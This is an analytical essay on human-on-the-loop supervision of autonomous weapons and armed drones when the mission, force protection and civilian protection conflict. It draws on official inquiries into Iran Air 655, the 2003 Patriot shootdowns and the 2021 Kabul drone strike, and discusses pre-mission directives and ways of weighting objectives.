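# Human-on-the-loop control and handover in autonomous weapons and drones when objectives conflict

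## Human-on-the-loop control and the three goals that can conflict

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target without further human command. Under human-on-the-loop control, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have worked this way for decades, mostly with guns and missiles that shoot down other missiles. Interest has since spread to armed drones, where one person can watch several at once and waiting for approval of each shot may make it too late to help.

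The supervisor watching the machine has little to decide while its orders agree. Problems arise when the orders conflict, for example when the attack that would finish the mission would also kill bystanders, or when sparing the bystanders would leave the supervisor's own soldiers exposed. One proposal is that the machine should detect the conflict and return the decision to a person. This process is called a handover, and it lasts from the first alert until the person's command takes effect.

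### Who starts the attack and who can stop it

Every attack involves selecting a target and engaging it. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Engaging a target means using force against it, by firing a gun, releasing a missile or, if the drone is itself the munition, diving at the target. The Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Dutch government, calls selection and engagement "critical functions" to separate them from other things weapons do on their own, such as refuelling in the air.

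Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, divides weapons into the usual three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon attacks only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The practical difference between the first two is that a human-on-the-loop weapon will go ahead with an attack if the operator does nothing.

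Israel's Harpy is the standard example of a weapon with nobody on the loop. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks radar installations that match its criteria. According to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, the people who launch it know what type of target it will hit, and where and how long it will search, but not which individual radar it will find.

On-the-loop control has its longest record in air defence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found automatic air defence systems in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. One of them is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that guards a ship at close range. Its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within set limits. If all three are true,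 the gun can fire, and the operator can abort. The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job. Longer-range systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome can run in either mode, depending on how imminent the threat is.

Tanks carry active protection systems, which react faster than these guns and fire at incoming anti-tank missiles. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, 10 metres would be enough. No one can supervise individual shots at that speed, so once the system is running, the crew can only turn it off. The problem is milder in slower systems. The Advisory Council on International Affairs concedes that the controllers of Goalkeeper and Patriot may not manage to intervene before a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down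 after one.

A weapon can also let its user choose the mode. DODAAM, a South Korean manufacturer, designed its Super aEgis II gun turret to detect, warn and shoot people without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added in-the-loop and on-the-loop settings. DODAAM said every customer at the time had chosen to keep a person in the loop, according to a 2015 BBC article cited by SIPRI.

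PAX, a Dutch campaign group, accepts in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that the defensive naval guns Goalkeeper and Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. This is probably largely because of where they are used. An incoming missile over open water carries no passengers and seldom has civilians near it, whereas a drone over a road may be attacking vehicles with people inside and civilians close by.

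### Which loop?

The word "loop" came from engineering, where it described an actual circuit of signals. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to a drawing of a remotely supervised machine by the engineer T. B. Sheridan and co-workers. In the drawing, signals run from sensors to a controller, then to motors, and back to the sensors. The circuit also passes through a person, and the drawing shows where.

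In everyday speech, "keep me in the loop" has the much weaker meaning "tell me what is going on". Wilson and colleagues think people switch between the two senses without noticing. This matters for supervision because someone who receives a drone's video, but whose stop command arrives too late, can watch the attack without being able to control it. A brochure could still truthfully describe that person as on the loop.

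Even in the engineering sense, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which task the loop covers. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the term, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. In the same car, the driver is in the loop if the task is driving, but on it if the task is only keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

With weapons, the loop can be as small as one shot. A British training card made with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and launches the missile. It flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance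 that follows.

The loop can also cover a whole mission. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted fighter, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot's role to calling plays. DiNapoli is tempted to describe such a pilot as on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

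The widest loop is the whole targeting process, in which staff set objectives, choose targets and weapons, and consider the consequences for civilians, often long before takeoff. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, uses the example of an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided weapons. Its description of even this routine strike covers much more than the pilot's release of the bomb. The Advisory Council on International Affairs calls the whole process the "wider loop" and calls selection and engagement the "narrow loop". Under the wider definition, even Harpy has people in its loop, because people decided to launch it.

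Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the wider-loop approach as too permissive because it lets a state claim human control based on planning alone. Members of the green-left party GroenLinks objected in the Dutch parliament that the government was promoting control in the wider loop when it should have insisted on at least a person on the loop, according to the state's official record, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The narrow loop is the one that matters for handover, because planners can do a great deal to prevent a conflict between goals, but only the person watching can act once one appears.

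A label may also describe what a weapon can do rather than how it is used. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive explained that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the target may not be chosen aboard the drone. Software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones can choose it instead, in which case a supervisor who watches one drone's camera is not monitoring the system that selects the targets.

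Officials have nonetheless found "on the loop" attractive. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, told senators that the forces had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to act "at the speed of relevance". Machines would do what they could, and the system would pick out the decisions that people must make on ethical grounds. DiNapoli quotes this testimony to show how the vocabulary multiplied. The handover O'Shaughnessy described also depends on the large technical assumption that a machine can recognise an ethical decision when one comes up.

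### Mission, civilians and one's own side

The mission is the task a commander sets, such as destroying a launcher, guarding a bridge or getting a convoy through. Civilian protection means sparing people who take no part in the fighting, along with their homes, vehicles and hospitals. Force protection means keeping one's own troops, vehicles and bases from harm. Most of the time, one course of action serves all three goals. A Phalanx that shoots down a missile over empty sea protects the ship, lets it continue its mission and harms no civilians.

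When the goals conflict, holding fire is not always safe, because people can be harmed if the threat is real. The Department of Defense is explicit that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, rather than never attacking.

This trade-off already affects which weapons militaries acquire and what those weapons can target. Many active protection systems fire explosive rounds to protect a tank, which endangers anyone walking beside it. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the United States had never formally acquired such a system, and gave the possible danger to civilians and friendly troops as one apparent reason. The land version of Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at small attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong target on land.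 In both cases, people weighed force protection against the safety of bystanders when acquiring or designing the weapon, well before any engagement.

The law of war limits how these goals may be weighed against each other. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians where circumstances permit. It also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, a duty close to the role of a supervisor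 on the loop.

In addition to the law, a military has rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. These rules are often stricter than the law.

Distinction is easier to represent in a program than proportionality. It prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the military advantage, and a program can represent that prohibition even if its sensors can't reliably tell who is a civilian. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, which have no common unit, and two conscientious officers may reach different conclusions. The law therefore rules out some options and leaves others to judgment, and the hard conflicts arise among the latter.

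### Forty seconds on a convoy road

In an invented case, an armed drone escorts a convoy of aid workers and a few soldiers. Its supervisor is on the loop, so the drone may fire at a vehicle that threatens the convoy unless she stops it. A truck that may carry a bomb approaches, with a civilian bus right beside it. The time budget, which is the time left in which a decision can still change the outcome, is forty seconds. The supervisor watches six drones and is currently looking at a different one.

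The mission is to get the aid through, and force protection means protecting the soldiers. Civilian protection covers the bus passengers, the aid workers, and the truck driver if he is just in a hurry. An order to "put civilians first" therefore doesn't settle whether the drone should shoot, because civilians are at risk whether or not it does.

The goals may only seem to conflict. A second drone might look into the back of the truck and find it empty, or the convoy might be able to turn into a side street and let the truck pass. The sensible response to such an apparent conflict is to resolve it by looking again or replanning. Alerting the supervisor would mostly waste her attention.

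Now suppose the side street is blocked and the truck is covered, but the rules of engagement forbid firing whenever a bus is within the blast area, whatever the danger to the convoy. This is a ranked conflict, in which the goals really clash but someone with authority has already decided which takes priority. The drone holds its fire. People in the convoy may die as a result, and the ranking may be a bad one, but nobody has to choose between the goals in forty seconds.

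Suppose the objectives also have no agreed ranking. The rules permit both firing at a vehicle that threatens the convoy and holding fire. Proportionality depends on how likely the bomb is and how many people are on the bus, and the drone has only rough estimates of both. Firing may kill the passengers, while waiting may kill everyone in the convoy. No available and permitted action meets every objective, and without a ranking, nothing settles which should give way. This is an irreconcilable conflict, the kind handover exists for. The supervisor may well have no better information than the drone does. The argument for asking her is that a person should make such a choice and answer for it, an idea close to the contested standard of meaningful human control.

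Which of these cases a conflict falls into depends partly on the time available. Given ten minutes, someone could send a drone to look under the truck's cover, and a conflict that had been irreconcilable would turn out to be only apparent. It also depends on how well the drone classifies conflicts. A drone that treats every apparent conflict as irreconcilable will flood its supervisor with alerts, and if all six drones call at once with forty seconds each, she has less than seven seconds per drone. A drone that makes the opposite mistake, applying a ranking written for some other situation, will act promptly without raising an alert, so the supervisor will have no reason to check it.

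### What fielded systems are known to do

Public accounts of weapons in service describe simpler methods than these. According to SIPRI, close-in guns engage the most imminent threat to whatever they protect. Iron Dome estimates where a rocket will land and whether it is worth using an interceptor on it. To protect civilian and friendly aircraft, crews update air defence systems with their flight paths, which the systems use to derive zones where they can safely fire. Some systems also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft can answer, but an aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile.

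These rankings and exclusion zones, set in advance, are meant to keep the weapon from ever facing a conflict between goals. SIPRI's account of air defence doesn't describe any step in which a system checks whether it can meet all its objectives and, if it can't, prompts a person to choose which takes priority.

That is weak evidence about what exists. The survey dates from 2017, and SIPRI warns that information on how these systems operate is scarce and that the criteria active protection systems use to rank threats are classified. Public information on newer drones is not much better. CSIS says target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but that no one has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that the V2U can already find, select and attack targets without an operator.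 Neither source describes a drone that detects a conflict between its goals. A military could have such a function in service without disclosing it, but on the public evidence, much of what follows describes proposals and prototypes.

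## Four engagements in which human supervision failed

Official inquiries into mistaken attacks are among the best public evidence of how much a supervisor can do once a weapon is close to firing. Four cases are especially useful. A US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, US Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one in 2003, and a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

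In all four engagements, the attackers believed they were protecting their own side. They or their equipment had misidentified the target, so the people in charge didn't see that protecting their forces conflicted with protecting civilians or friendly aircrew. A machine designed to hand over control when its objectives conflict could fail in the same way, because if it misclassified an airliner as a fighter, it would detect no conflict.

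### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai, climbing inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit it and killed all 290 people aboard.

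The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) drew on tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and feeds the crew's displays. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had tracked the Airbus correctly throughout. But Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to.

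The crew first erred in using identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query that aircraft answer with a code. One crew member selected the Airbus on his IFF equipment as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone he was querying stayed near the airfield while the plane flew on. He saw a military code, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14.

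Then the crew got the altitude wrong. From about 15 nautical miles out, the man who relayed tracking information to the ship's commanders reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was still climbing. The inquiry compared the tapes with what three crew members recalled:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
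| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Faulty memory may explain part of the gap. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles struck. But several people testified that they had heard reports of a descent before the captain fired.

The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and a hard turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat centre. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, counted only the final approach and estimated less than a minute.

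Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, so he had doubts and held off. He also had reason not to wait much longer. Iraq had mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark the year before, and rules of engagement revised after that attack allowed captains to respond before being shot at.

Several other people could have stopped the attack. Someone in the combat centre told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. His chief air-defence adviser had a readout in front of him that would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he trusted the reports he was hearing. The regional commander agreed to the attack on condition that the Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but he had no live data link to check the identification. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, judged the aircraft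 harmless and turned his attention elsewhere. The published timeline records no message telling Rogers of that judgment.

Rogers ran his ship by "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. Human-on-the-loop control works in much the same way, with a machine in place of the subordinates. Rogers could overrule his subordinates, but he relied on them to tell him when he should.

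The inquiry and its reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty found no negligence. He attributed the errors largely to stress, fixation on one task and "scenario fulfillment", or fitting the evidence to an expected story. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal, and he censured the adviser for passing it on unchecked. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive and held Iran principally responsible. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

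A better display might have saved the airliner if Crist was right. On Crowe's account, Rogers might well have fired even knowing the aircraft was climbing, because it was still approaching and had not responded to his warnings.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Vincennes crew made a mistake even though their computer was right, but early in the invasion of Iraq it was the computer that was wrong. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer misidentified an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The soldiers queried the aircraft by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

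The US Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms.

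The inquiry listed many other causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery hadn't loaded the codes for another IFF mode that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. In practice, only these soldiers could stop the attack, and they had little outside information that might have led them to do so.

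*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the soldiers had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry counted those same rules among the causes, so the two conclusions are compatible.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to make sure they could recheck a target before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes the change in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, Patriot's on-the-loop setting, but kept their launchers on standby so the system couldn't fire immediately.

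On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

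Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. Once the launcher had fired, the only safeguard left was to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do that. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and may never have known that they had engaged a friendly jet.

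The public version of the official findings is much less detailed than Hawley's account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that, according to a Central Command summary, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary didn't explain the mistake. Its release took more than 20 months, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). Hawley's account also differs in substance. He says the batteries were shooting at a missile that didn't exist, so they hadn't mistaken the F/A-18 for anything. If so, better IFF on the jet might not have prevented the shootdown.

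The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed both shootdowns on unreliable IFF, poor information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare error was likely to lead Patriot to hit a friendly aircraft eventually.

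The Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Anyone who wants to slow the system down has to consider both that record and the deaths of the three aircrew.

### The drone strike in Kabul

In the strike of 29 August 2021, people controlled the drone, interpreted its video and decided to fire, and automation played no comparable part. US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans three days earlier. Commanders expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla.

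Observers tracked one car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation, and the containers that the observers took for explosives probably held water. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home, killing Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and that November reported no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Surveillance video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. If anyone on the strike team had recognised the child, they would have had a last good chance to call off the attack.

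Force protection would have conflicted directly with civilian protection in that courtyard if the car had held a bomb, but the car threatened nobody. The team had far longer to find that out than Rogers or the Patriot crews did, but they spent much of the day interpreting what they saw as evidence of a threat they already believed in.

### How far the comparison goes

The four cases involved different kinds of control. Rogers turned a firing key himself. The British inquiry says the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile, although they relied on the computer's classification. Only the F/A-18 shootdown is a clear case of a weapon firing without anyone intending it to. People controlled the Kabul strike throughout, which shows that human control doesn't guarantee restraint.

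*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a first-hand example from ground combat. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

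Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions, because he doubts that software can judge intent in the confusion of ground combat. But he thinks AI might have helped him by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. This account is one officer's recollection, not an inquiry. It still complicates the usual advice to seek confirmation, because Ramos had confirmation from several sources and all of them were wrong.

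Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which favours certifying weapons over requiring human control of each attack, recounts a similar error from 1994. Two US F-15 pilots mistook a pair of American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a US surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s didn't know this.

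Some critics nevertheless blame such failures mainly on a lack of time. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, uses the Patriot shootdowns to illustrate the danger of giving people only a short time to veto an attack. He argues that haste strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. That fits the Tornado shootdown fairly well, but the Kabul team made a similar error after eight hours. Extra time is useful mainly if the supervisor has some way to discover that the identification is wrong.

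Counting these failures also can't show how often supervision works. Most of the inquiries exist because people died, and an engagement that a supervisor stopped rarely leaves a public report. None of the inquiries described above documents a supervisor halting a mistaken automatic attack. The closest account is an anecdote in The Register (2004) in which a technical representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursts in shouting "Don't shoot!", but it is second-hand and therefore weak evidence.

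The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes another Patriot incident in 2003, in which a US F-16 pilot found a Patriot radar trained on his aircraft and disabled it with a missile. No soldiers were injured.

A similar error occurred in December 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed a second, according to the command investigation reported in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

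The inquiries compared here don't cover the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, so it isn't evidence for or against human supervision. It would be relevant to handover only if investigators established how the school came to be hit and whether any automated function played a part.

### Design requirements

A system that handed over control only when it detected a conflict between objectives would probably not have done so in any of these cases. The system also needs to respond to uncertainty about what the target is. If the Patriot computer had allowed for the possibility that the Tornado was a friendly jet with faulty IFF, it could have calculated that firing would save the battery if the track was a missile but kill two allies if it was the jet, and alerted a person to that conflict. Deciding how much uncertainty should trigger an alert is difficult, because a war with 41,000 friendly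 sorties would produce many uncertain tracks.

Supervisors also need to see evidence that could show a target is mislabelled. The large screens on the Vincennes couldn't show altitude in real time, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended looking at ways to add it. Crowe suggested simply displaying "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also wanted the zone for IFF queries to follow the selected aircraft automatically.

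Someone outside the immediate danger should have independent information and a working link to the person deciding whether to fire, so that they can object. Requiring their permission for every shot is much more restrictive. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request authorisation.

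A command that prepares a weapon to fire must never also fire it. The officer who readied the launchers should have been able to see that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the system could have required a separate confirmation before the first shot.

Finally, the software and training have to match where the weapon will operate. In the Tornado case, this would have meant narrower criteria based on Iraq's missiles and more practice with false alarms. Fogarty proposed exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners close to simulated enemies. Hawley warns that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode. But he isn't confident that training can solve the problem. After more than 35 years of working with Patriot, he considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system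 reliably.

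## Settling priorities before the mission

A supervisor with a minute to decide whether to stop an attack has no time to work out how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Commanders and their staffs may have days, so it makes sense for them to settle what they can before the weapon takes off. They can settle quite a lot, but nobody can foresee every situation, and people who have thought hard about the ethics of war disagree about what the priorities should be.

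### Limits that commanders can set

The easiest things to settle in advance are what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes a checklist for staffs to complete before each use of an autonomous weapon. It would cover flight paths, the areas where the weapon may engage targets, and how long it may operate without human contact. Staffs could also vary the permitted targets by munition and by phase of the operation, as the Army already does when it coordinates artillery and other fire support.

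Tightly limiting the area where a weapon can operate can partly make up for its poor ability to tell targets apart. Deveraux cites a 2018 US paper to the United Nations with a hypothetical example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there would be much like shelling it. A weapon used on a public road could not be confined to a military objective in this way.

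Limits on target types are cruder. Deveraux considers forbidding attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. A stricter rule would permit only distinctive targets, such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles. He thinks the stricter rule would address the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons much less useful. On the convoy road, a ban on firing at anything that looks like a civilian truck would protect innocent drivers, but it would also prevent the weapon from stopping a truck bomb.

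Commanders can also set a level of expected civilian harm above which a subordinate must ask for permission. The US military used to do this with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which was gone from US doctrine by 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended such numbers because they forced commanders to discuss, before entering a theatre of war, how many civilian casualties they would accept. But a cut-off only determines who decides. An attack that will probably kill one civilian may still be disproportionate if the target has very little military value.

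The level of command can also depend on the weapon. Deveraux suggests that divisions or joint task forces should control the most controversial systems, which would operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions should control the others. He warns against requiring the most senior officials to approve every release, because units would then rarely get to use the weapons.

Some decisions should stay with a person no matter how good the planning is. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland argues that people bear the duty to obey the law of war, so those responsible for a weapon need enough information about the attack and enough power over the weapon to fulfil that duty. He doesn't conclude that someone must approve every shot. States already tolerate missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that nobody watches.

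One way to apply McFarland's test is to reserve for a human any decision that would increase the risk the commander originally accepted. Such decisions include adding a type of target, extending the search into a town and raising the limit on civilian harm. US policy already does this in part. As Deveraux reads it, an autonomous weapon that can't complete its mission within its set time and area may not give itself a new mission without guidance from an operator.

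### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such decisions into an "advance control directive" that a commander signs before deployment. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt thinks the idea could keep commanders responsible for systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, or so slowly that anyone watching would lose concentration.

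The commander would do most of the planning in simulation, working through scenarios with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would slow down a fast engagement to examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that its few decisions came close together. They would then draw up the system's options and the conditions that trigger each one. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the actions the commander had authorised, and keep a record for later review.

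Devitt leaves the directive's exact contents to each country, but her outline includes the system's capabilities, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and its legal obligations. It also includes the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. She argues that if a state can justify using an autonomous weapon, a directive should set out that justification, but she doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

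The directive would also have to cover inaction. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, and asks whether it should reveal its position to help them. The vessel's mission conflicts with civilian safety even though nobody is considering an attack. A commander who had thought about this beforehand could at least give the vessel an instruction.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent isn't encouraging, since research has often failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter. Circumstances near the end of life change quickly, and patients and doctors find it very hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth. She replies that planners can restrict a machine to functions they understand, and that the machine can't revise or depart from what the commander authorised. The restriction would help, but obedience is less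 of an advantage, because a machine that follows its directive perfectly will still do the wrong thing if the directive doesn't fit the situation.

Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent. A patient's directive is less valid if the patient signed it on the basis of misleading information, and she thinks a commander who received only part of the relevant information is similarly not fully responsible. This standard is hard to meet with software, because a commander may have written down sensible priorities without understanding how a programmer turned them into a rule.

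### Hard limits, strict rankings and weighted scores

There are three common ways to write such a rule. A hard limit excludes an option whatever its advantages, like the earlier rule against firing when a bus is within the blast area. A strict ranking puts the objectives in order and compares the options on the first objective, moving to the second only to break a tie. A weighted score rates every option on every objective, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results.

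Suppose the escort drone is now guarding a convoy of soldiers and military supplies, with no aid workers. The suspicious truck is approaching with the bus beside it. The drone's software rates attacking and holding fire from 0 to 1, where 1 means the option fully serves the objective.

| | Attack | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Force protection | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Civilian protection | 0.2 | 0.9 |
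| Total with equal weights | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Total with civilian weight doubled | 2.2 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, the drone attacks. If the civilian weight is 2 and the others stay at 1, it holds fire. Attacking scores 1.8 + 0.2*w* and holding scores 0.7 + 0.9*w*, where *w* is the civilian weight, so the drone switches from attacking to holding fire when *w* passes about 1.57, even if nothing on the road has changed. Whoever chose the weight decided whether the soldiers or the bus passengers would bear more of the danger, and nobody asked the supervisor to make that decision during the mission.

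The choice of scale can have the same effect and is easier to miss. Suppose a score of 0 for civilian protection means ten expected deaths and 1 means none. Eight deaths then score 0.2 and one death scores 0.9, as in the table. If 0 means forty deaths instead, eight deaths score 0.8 and one death scores 0.975. Attacking now then wins by 3.4 to 2.65, even with the civilian weight doubled. A commander who checked only the weights would think the software gave civilians priority.

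A strict ranking of objectives needs no weights. The drone holds fire if civilian protection ranks first and attacks if force protection does. But a strict ranking doesn't account for how much the options differ. If civilian protection ranks first, an option scoring 0.90 on it beats one scoring 0.89, even if the first would lose the convoy and the second would save it. Planners could treat close scores as ties, but they would then have to decide how close the scores must be, which is another judgment about how much civilian risk to accept.

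A hard limit requiring at least 0.5 for civilian protection would exclude the attack, however valuable the mission. Hard limits therefore suit prohibitions, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. However, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite results, even though the scores may be rough estimates. Hard limits also don't determine which of the remaining options to choose, and several limits together may exclude every option, which the system then has to detect.

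Planners can combine the methods by applying hard limits first, then a ranking, and using weights only for lesser matters such as fuel or the possible loss of the drone. This keeps weights out of choices between lives, where they can do the most damage. Even in those choices, weights have the advantage that a lawyer can inspect them before the mission and object. An officer who decides in forty seconds also trades some lives against others, but nobody can inspect how the officer weighs them.

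### How much risk soldiers should accept

None of these methods can determine how a commander should rank soldiers against civilians. The best-known recent dispute about this began with a doctrine for fighting terrorists, published in 2005 by the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, summarises their position as a strict ranking in which a state's own civilians, and others under its effective control, come first, its soldiers second, and civilians outside its effective control third.

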